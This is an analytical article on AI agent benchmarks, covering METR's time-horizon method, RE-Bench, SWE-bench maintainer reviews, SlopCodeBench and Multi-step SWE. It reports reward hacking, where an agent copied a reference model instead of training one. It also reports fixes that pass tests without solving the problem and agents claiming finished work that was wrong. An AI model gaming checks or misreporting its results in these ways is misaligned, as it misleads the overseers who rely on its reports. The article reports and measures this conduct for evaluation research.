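Agents no longer trail the human reference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives the model an average normalised score of 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On the fine-tuning script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time to 47 seconds, half the human reference time. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline score, but because METR's scale is logarithmic, the score is about 1.65.

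These averages are higher than a single run would typically achieve. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the model got 16 two-hour attempts, and that in most environments only the best one counted. Google DeepMind also left out the chatbot and Rust environments because they need internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, but Google DeepMind still considered the model to be below the company's alert threshold for automating AI research.

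METR also uses a pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench when combining it with HCAST. A run passes if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. The table shows the success rates that Kwa and colleagues reported on both benchmarks.

| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 46% | 11% |
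| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published run logs, lists pass rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, so this version of the test can show almost no further improvement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, calls the combined set of tasks "nearly saturated".

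The graded version can still distinguish between models that all pass, at least where a better solution is possible. METR intended this. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, METR's Neev Parikh explains that a task is less useful once someone can reach the maximum score.

An open-ended score also gives agents more reason to look for shortcuts. The interview describes an agent that was supposed to train a model quickly. Instead, it copied the reference model and changed it without doing any training, which met the formal criteria in almost no time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a task's automatic check without doing what its designers intended. METR now searches runs for signs of reward hacking, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR publishes a result.

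### Many tasks or few

In the table, the HCAST success rate rises fairly steadily from GPT-4 to o3, because its tasks vary so much in length that there are always some a model can only just complete. The RE-Bench pass rate stays near zero for two years and then jumps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet even does worse on RE-Bench than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with seven environments and about eight runs in each, the difference is only about four runs and could easily be chance.

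The graded averages are also sensitive to results in a single environment. If Google DeepMind used the same five environments for both Gemini models, an improvement of 1.15 in one of them would raise the average from 1.04 to 1.27. Gemini 3 Pro's earlier gain over the Gemini 2.5 models came mostly from two environments, where it scored about twice as high. It scored about the same in the other three.

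RE-Bench is closer to AI research than HCAST is. Its problems have no single right answer, and an agent has to decide which experiments are worth running. Most HCAST tasks have a definite end point, which makes them easier to score and cheaper to test on people.

### Long tasks and private tasks

HCAST has many tasks, but few long ones with measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an update that added 73 HCAST tasks to the combined set and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

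The time estimates can be poor. Nobody completed abstractapplic's task under METR's timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester abstractapplic had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. Abstractapplic says they reported honestly, but METR's data still lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

When abstractapplic removed all tasks with estimated times, METR's overall trend barely changed. One likely reason is that the agents of the time failed nearly all of those tasks anyway, so it made little difference whether METR rated them at 10 hours or 18. Errors in the estimates matter more now that agents can complete some of the longest tasks.

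METR keeps most HCAST tasks private so that models don't train on them, but this protects them only partially. In the reply to abstractapplic, Kwa sorted 91 tasks by how private they were. As far as METR knew, only 32 were fully private, and 35 had solutions somewhere online. RE-Bench is more open. METR published its environments but put some of the solution files behind a password.

Keeping tasks private also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Independent researchers could inspect SWE-bench's tests and show that many were unfair, but for most of HCAST they have to rely on METR's own checks. Those checks led METR to remove 15 tasks from the combined set and revise 53 in the 2026 update, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to reward-hack.

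## How are task results turned into a time-horizon trend?

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR devised this measure because most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a trend over many years. GPT-2, from 2019, would score close to zero on HCAST, and the best models of 2026 solve nearly all of it, but METR can estimate a time horizon for each of them.

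The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR finds that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

### From runs to a success curve

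METR starts with how long each task takes a person, usually measured from timed attempts. The original set had 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, the seven RE-Bench problems (each counted as eight hours), and 66 "software atomic actions" that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One of these short tasks asks which of four files is a shell script: run.sh, run.txt, run.py or run.md. Kwa and colleagues added the short tasks so they could measure models from before 2023.

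An agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

Testing an agent on another task would usually add more information than repeating a run, because for the most part an agent either can do a particular task or can't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%.

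For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the observed successes and failures. If a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

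METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so four variants of one task count as much as two unrelated tasks.

### A two-hour horizon in numbers

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 follow-up study by METR, reports an average slope of about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

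For a model with a two-hour horizon, an eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the expression inside σ is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. The model's chance of success is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%.

To find the model's 80% horizon, we start from the success probability and solve for task length. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, which is a factor of about five. The 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of two hours, or 24 minutes.

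| Human time for the task | Predicted success with a two-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The curve is gradual. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about a third of one-hour tasks but completes some that take a full working day. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

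Even the 80% horizon is too long for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, because the model still fails one in five tasks of that length. The formula would put this model's 99% horizon at about 36 seconds, but METR does not report 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

### A line through the best models

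METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line through the frontier models. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, so the horizon takes the same time to double whether it starts at five minutes or five hours. If this doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months and about 10 for 3.6 months.

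METR's first published trend, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. The paper by Kwa and colleagues, which includes slightly later models, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, nearly 12 doublings in about six years. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the doubling time. But o3 was well above the trend line, which suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024.

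Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of the trend line than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in difficulty for models, and different models tend to find the same tasks hard. If METR chose two-hour tasks that were unusually easy for models, most models' horizons would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the line without making it much steeper. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift a forecast by only about 23 months at the seven-month doubling time.

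Errors in the time estimates distort the trend more when they affect some task lengths more than others. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using its reviewers' time estimates, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. This may be because the reviewers underestimated the easier tasks most. Weak models mainly solve easy tasks, so their horizons would be too short and the later rise too steep.

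### The same models on different tasks

The choice of tasks affects the trend even when METR makes all the measurements. In its January 2026 revision, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, most of which have estimated human times. When METR measured 14 models again, most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error, but the trend became steeper.

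| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

The top row is a weak test of the revision because METR did not remeasure the pre-2023 models and used their old horizons in both columns.

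The estimates since 2023 changed because the time horizons of the oldest models in that period fell and those of the newest rose. The time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 for the first version of GPT-4 and from 8.5 to 3.6 for a later version. It rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5.

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old tasks (4.7 doublings) and 61 times on the revised tasks (5.9 doublings). The two models were released about 29 months apart, so the doubling time between them is 6.2 months on the old tasks and 4.9 months on the revised ones.

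METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs. It had also switched evaluation software, but this had a relatively small effect. METR explains the steeper trend by the added tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new task set better overall.

The 95% intervals for the two estimates since 2023 overlap (129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 on the revised ones), but this doesn't show that the difference is just noise. METR points out that these intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the old tasks are still in the revised set. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that the two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent measurements.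 A 34-day shift from replacing or revising part of the set is therefore more meaningful than the overlap suggests.

Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. In its 2025 follow-up, METR applied a similar method to existing benchmarks in other domains. On tests of programming, science questions and mathematics, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. These results are rougher than those from METR's own tasks, because many of the benchmarks had only estimates of how long the tasks take humans, or only an overall score for each model.

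### Why METR stopped trusting readings above 16 hours

To estimate a model's time horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models usually failed.

METR's Ajeya Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but still concludes that the prediction was too low.

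An example shows why the intervals become so wide. Suppose METR had ten 16-hour tasks and the horizon depended on those alone, with a slope of 0.6. A model that solved six of them would get a horizon of 26 hours, one that solved seven would get 43 hours, and one that solved eight would get 79 hours. Each extra success raises the horizon by more than half, so a single broken task, or one wrong estimate of how long people need, could change the result a great deal. The actual calculation also uses the shorter tasks, but they constrain the estimate less once the model solves almost all of them.

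When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Such a measurement is still evidence that a model can do long tasks, but we can't tell from it whether the horizon is closer to 20 hours or 60, a difference of more than one and a half doublings.

### The November 2026 update

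METR needed longer tasks to continue the trend. On 20 November 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

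*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the frontier horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that horizon is at the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2026, since Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours.

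Growth of 10 times a year is three times as fast as METR's first headline figure of March 2025, but it isn't clearly faster than the trend since 2024. It means a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. METR's January estimates for the period since 2024 were 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the revised ones. The update is therefore stronger evidence of continued fast growth than of another acceleration.

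METR warns that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive because four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and some would probably fail. Errors in these estimates could distort the trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 40 hours in about 10.5 months. If METR's estimates for the week-long tasks were twice the true times, while its times for shorter tasks were right, the later horizon would be 20 hours and the doubling time over the same period would be about 5.5 months.

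The update also includes a few tasks that require judgment and have no automatic check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. METR's staff scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

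In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results suggest that a week-long horizon on checkable work does not carry over to work whose quality people have to judge. With so few judgment tasks, it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them, and METR has no comparable doubling time for them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

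Data from AI companies also suggests that models have a much longer horizon on METR's tasks than on everyday work. The investor and author Ramez Naam used published internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to calculate 80% horizons on real tasks. These were about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly 5 and 11 hours. Part of the gap could arise because METR's ratings assume someone new to a project. If the companies' figures reflect employees who know the code, the same model would have a much shorter horizon by that standard.

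### Where human time is a poor guide to difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. This assumption can be tested, and it doesn't hold everywhere.

Video is a clear exception because accuracy falls only slowly as videos get longer. METR reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, even though nobody had tested the model on videos that long. METR considers a horizon meaningless for a benchmark if most models have a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling the length divides the odds of success by less than about 1.28.

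METR's software tasks pass this test easily, but Nguyen and Fithian found that they do less well over one range of task lengths. They analysed 26 models on the 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a single flexible curve for all the models. The curve was close to a straight line at most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a 30-minute task is typically not much harder for a model than a 2-minute task.

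Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. A model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved very little at tasks of any length.

A flexible curve will nearly always fit existing data better than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it also predicted new data better. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves were more accurate on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same success curves.

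This weakens comparisons between models from the GPT-4 period more than it weakens the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability as a number, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these numbers matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore record relative ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

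The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range. If week-long tasks are barely harder for models than day-long tasks, a small improvement could move the horizon from a day to a week. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall while models continue to improve. A standard straight-line fit would not reveal either case.

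### How errors in human times affect the trend

The formula also treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, works out how uncertainty in these times affects the results. It also considers failed attempts and tasks that no person completed.

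The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks look longer when failures count.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

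These results are compatible because a doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task took people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, the first GPT-4's horizon would be 8 minutes instead of 3.5 and GPT-5's would be about 8 hours instead of 3.6, but GPT-5's would still be 61 times as long as GPT-4's.

The check is reassuring about errors that affect all task lengths in a similar way, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those people would finish faster than a typical professional, which would make the hardest tasks, and therefore the newest models' horizons, look too short. METR's trend would then understate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to find out.

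## Which benchmarks come closest to real software work?

A developer who adds a feature to an existing program first has to work out how the program is organised. They then decide how the feature should behave and where its code belongs, write the code, fix the bugs, and write tests that will catch later mistakes. Months later they may have to extend the feature and find that an early shortcut gets in the way. An AI researcher who codes does all of this and also has to choose which experiments are worth running.

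SWE-bench mostly tests one part of software work, repairing a known fault in somebody else's code. Three benchmarks from 2026 cover parts it leaves out. Scale AI's SWE Atlas (described in Siegel, 2026, *SWE Atlas is Complete*) has agents answer questions about code, write tests and reorganise programs. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs several times and measures how the code deteriorates. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) sets chains of larger requests, each with a time limit of two to four hours.

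| Skill | Benchmarks that test it | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding unfamiliar code | SWE Atlas directly; SWE-bench as part of each repair | Rubric for the answers; hidden tests for the repair |
| Fixing bugs | SWE-bench Verified and Pro, some HCAST tasks | The developers' tests, or a scoring program |
| Designing features | SlopCodeBench, Multi-step SWE, part of SWE-Bench Pro | Hidden tests of what the program does |
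| Writing tests | SWE Atlas | Whether the agent's tests fail on broken code |
| Keeping code maintainable | SWE Atlas, SlopCodeBench | Existing tests and checks for leftover code; measures of complexity and repetition |
| Building on one's own earlier work | SlopCodeBench, Multi-step SWE | Hidden tests after every change, usually including earlier requirements |
| Choosing what to try | RE-Bench | Improvement compared with an expert's solution |

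Deciding what to try is the skill these benchmarks cover least. RE-Bench tests it only indirectly, through the limited time an agent wastes on poor ideas, and METR has only a few tasks that require judgment.

### Would the maintainers accept the fix?

SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if it passes the tests. In a real project, maintainers also read the change before they merge it into the project's code. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often the two standards give the same result.

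METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests, and METR included 31 that had failed as a check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which fixes came from people.

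The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, even though all of them had originally been accepted. They were judging old code without the project's usual automatic checks, and some of their decisions were a matter of taste. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes maintainers would merge on 34% of the tasks gets a corrected score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

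On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. Maintainers would have merged their fixes on about 21%, or a little over 30% after the correction. METR puts the average corrected gap at 24 percentage points and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers judge AI and human fixes equally strictly. If they recognised some of the human fixes, which METR considers possible, the 68% is too high and the correction understates the models' performance. But METR also tried an easier standard, which counts a fix as successful if the maintainer thinks it is more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, and the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. So maintainers' objections to the last few details don't explain the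 whole gap.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the fix did not solve the reported problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more acceptable fixes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its share of acceptable fixes barely rose because many of its working fixes were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

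The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 suggests that test scores can rise faster than the share of usable fixes. METR estimates that the corrected merge rate grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the merge rate grew faster than the test score. The study is therefore only weak evidence about whether tests overstate progress, though it strongly supports the claim that they overstate how many fixes are usable.

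The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better fixes. Better prompts might also have solved many of the quality problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study used one harness, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations old.

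METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. In the sample of 31 failures across 27 tasks, maintainers would have accepted a fix on only one task. We would expect more, given the audits of SWE-bench's overly strict tests, but 27 tasks are too few to be sure.

### Code that works but isn't finished

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used larger tasks and a stricter standard. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two mature open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a general-purpose JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in METR's later sample from SWE-bench Verified.

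The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as is. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not properly make the requested change.

The four solutions still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had typically spent. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have high standards for tests and documentation, and the same code might have been acceptable in a small internal tool.

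None of the passing fixes were usable in the earlier study, compared with half in the later one. The later study had newer models, but it also had much smaller fixes and did not require tests, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

The 38% pass rate is close to what METR's time horizons predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and at the typical slope of 0.6, METR's curve predicts a 44% success rate on a 1.3-hour task. On real projects, the horizon therefore predicted fairly well whether the code would pass tests, but poorly whether anyone could use it without more work.

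*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger dataset of 456,000 pull requests that agents submitted to 61,000 repositories. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, at a time when headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. The comparison is loose because these agents did different tasks, and some changes may have been accepted only after revision. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl, argue that tests taken from one developer's solution are too narrow. They propose checking properties that any good solution should have, such as reusing existing code instead of copying it.

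### Questions, tests and refactoring

SWE Atlas has 284 tasks in three parts, each covering work that accompanies a fix. In Codebase QnA, an agent answers questions about a real repository, such as why a component behaves strangely or how two parts of the system interact. In Test Writing, it adds missing tests for an important behaviour. In Refactoring, it reorganises code without changing what the program does, for example by splitting a large component or moving shared logic to one place. The refactoring solutions change about twice as many lines as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

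When Scale AI completed the set in May 2026, the best scores were in the 40s on all three parts, while the best models scored in the high 50s on SWE-Bench Pro. The percentages are not on a common scale, so the gap doesn't prove that agents were worse at these skills. The errors are more informative, because many of the agents' tests looked thorough but still passed when the code was broken. Writing more tests did not necessarily help, and among models run in the same harness, the leading one wrote the fewest.

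When refactoring, agents usually kept the existing tests passing but missed some places that needed the same change, or left unused code behind. SWE-bench would not detect such leftover code. On Codebase QnA, Claude models often answered from reading the code even when the question required evidence from running it, while GPT models ran experiments but overlooked parts of the question.

SWE Atlas also measures consistency. Given three attempts at a task, models were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once as to succeed all three times. The rate of succeeding all three times matters more to someone who delegates a refactoring and can't easily check the result.

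Over about eight months, successive Claude Opus 4 models roughly tripled their score on Codebase QnA and more than doubled their scores on the other two parts, according to Siegel. Stronger models have come out since, so the May scores are probably well below what agents can do now.

### How code decays over repeated changes

All of these tasks end after one piece of work, so an agent never has to build on its own bad design. SlopCodeBench instead splits 36 problems into a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and the code it has written so far, but not its earlier conversation.

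One problem starts with a command-line tool that searches Python files. The next requirement adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add searches by code structure and automatic corrections, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built its first version around Python has to rewrite much of it, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can add languages easily. The requirements describe only what the tool should do, leaving the design to the agent.

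Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each added "if" raises it. Erosion is the share of total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10.

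Suppose a program has one large function and ten small ones. The large function has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 200. Each small function has a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so its mass is 20. Erosion is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%. If it writes five more small functions instead, erosion falls to 40%.

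Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and its quality declined faster. Asking the agents for clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but it did not slow the later decline, and the agents passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. To pass a checkpoint, a program must meet the new requirement and all earlier ones, so a bug from the second checkpoint can make it fail every later one. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% on the new requirements alone, and 66.8% on the tests of behaviour that the description explicitly mentions. Its low overall score therefore comes largely from inherited bugs and from cases the description doesn't explicitly mention.

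It is less clear how much erosion hurts the agents' performance. GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 both passed 10.7% of the checkpoints, although their erosion scores were 0.51 and 0.76. Badly organised code may cause problems only in projects longer than three to eight checkpoints, or when a person has to maintain it. For now, erosion and verbosity are better evidence about code quality than about whether an agent will fail at the next change.

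### Chains of multi-hour requests

Multi-step SWE applies the same idea to larger pieces of work. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, with a total time limit of 10 to 60 hours. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1, then updates it step by step to Lua 5.5. Other chains add features over successive releases, move old web applications to newer frameworks, or speed up parts of a library.

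Zeng and colleagues base each request and its tests on the same public material, to avoid SWE-bench's problem of tests that check for details the request doesn't state. For Lua, that material is the language's specification and official test suite. They also tried to cheat their own scoring programs. In one case, a program that stored earlier answers appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for their legitimate reference solution. They now change the inputs on every timed run.

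In the November 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of the chains, with a 95% interval of 11.6% to 25.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8%. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol tied at 10.1%. For 38 of the 69 chains, no model succeeded in any of its four attempts.

Multi-step SWE counts a chain as solved only if every step passes, which makes the score hard to interpret. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of eight steps will finish 17% of its chains, and one with a 90% chance will finish 43%. A jump in scores next year could therefore come from a modest improvement at each step.

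Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps. If the steps were independent, it would finish only about 1% of eight-step chains, but it finished 18.5%. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Either mistakes carry forward or some chains are much harder than others. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these two effects by starting each step from a correct solution.

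Agents rarely failed for lack of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and in 52% the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no shortcomings. Agents often checked their work only against the sample tests, or against tests that repeated their own misunderstanding. In a task to calculate web page layouts, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every sample test but misplaced some elements. Two sample tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. Agents that passed tended to compare their results with an independent source, such as the original application.

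The time limits do not measure how long people would need, so an eight-step chain with a 16-hour limit is not a 16-hour task in METR's sense. Converting an 18.5% solve rate into a time horizon would require timing people on the chains.

Zeng and colleagues explain that other new benchmarks also have large tasks but score the work only once. DeepSWE has 113 requests for new features in existing open-source projects and checks that the rest of the program still works. ProgramBench gives the agent only a compiled program and its documentation, and the agent must write a program that behaves the same way. FrontierSWE has 17 tasks with time limits of up to 20 hours and gives partial credit. ProgramBench tests design well because it accepts any internal structure, but DeepSWE is closer to everyday work, since developers seldom rebuild a program without seeing its code.

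### What agents achieve inside AI companies

Benchmark designers choose their tasks, whereas an AI company can observe the work its researchers actually give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete such work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

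Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Part of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If a tenth of the work had moved from the category with a 25% success rate to the one with a 79% rate, overall success would have risen by about 5 points even if the agents hadn't improved. But over 40% of the work would have had to move to explain the whole 23-point rise, so the agents probably improved as well. As researchers came to trust the agents, they may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

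In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. At an 80% success rate, METR's chart implies time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's chart predicts.

These conclusions depend a good deal on the 80% standard. The table applies METR's curve to OpenAI's two bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints.

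| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
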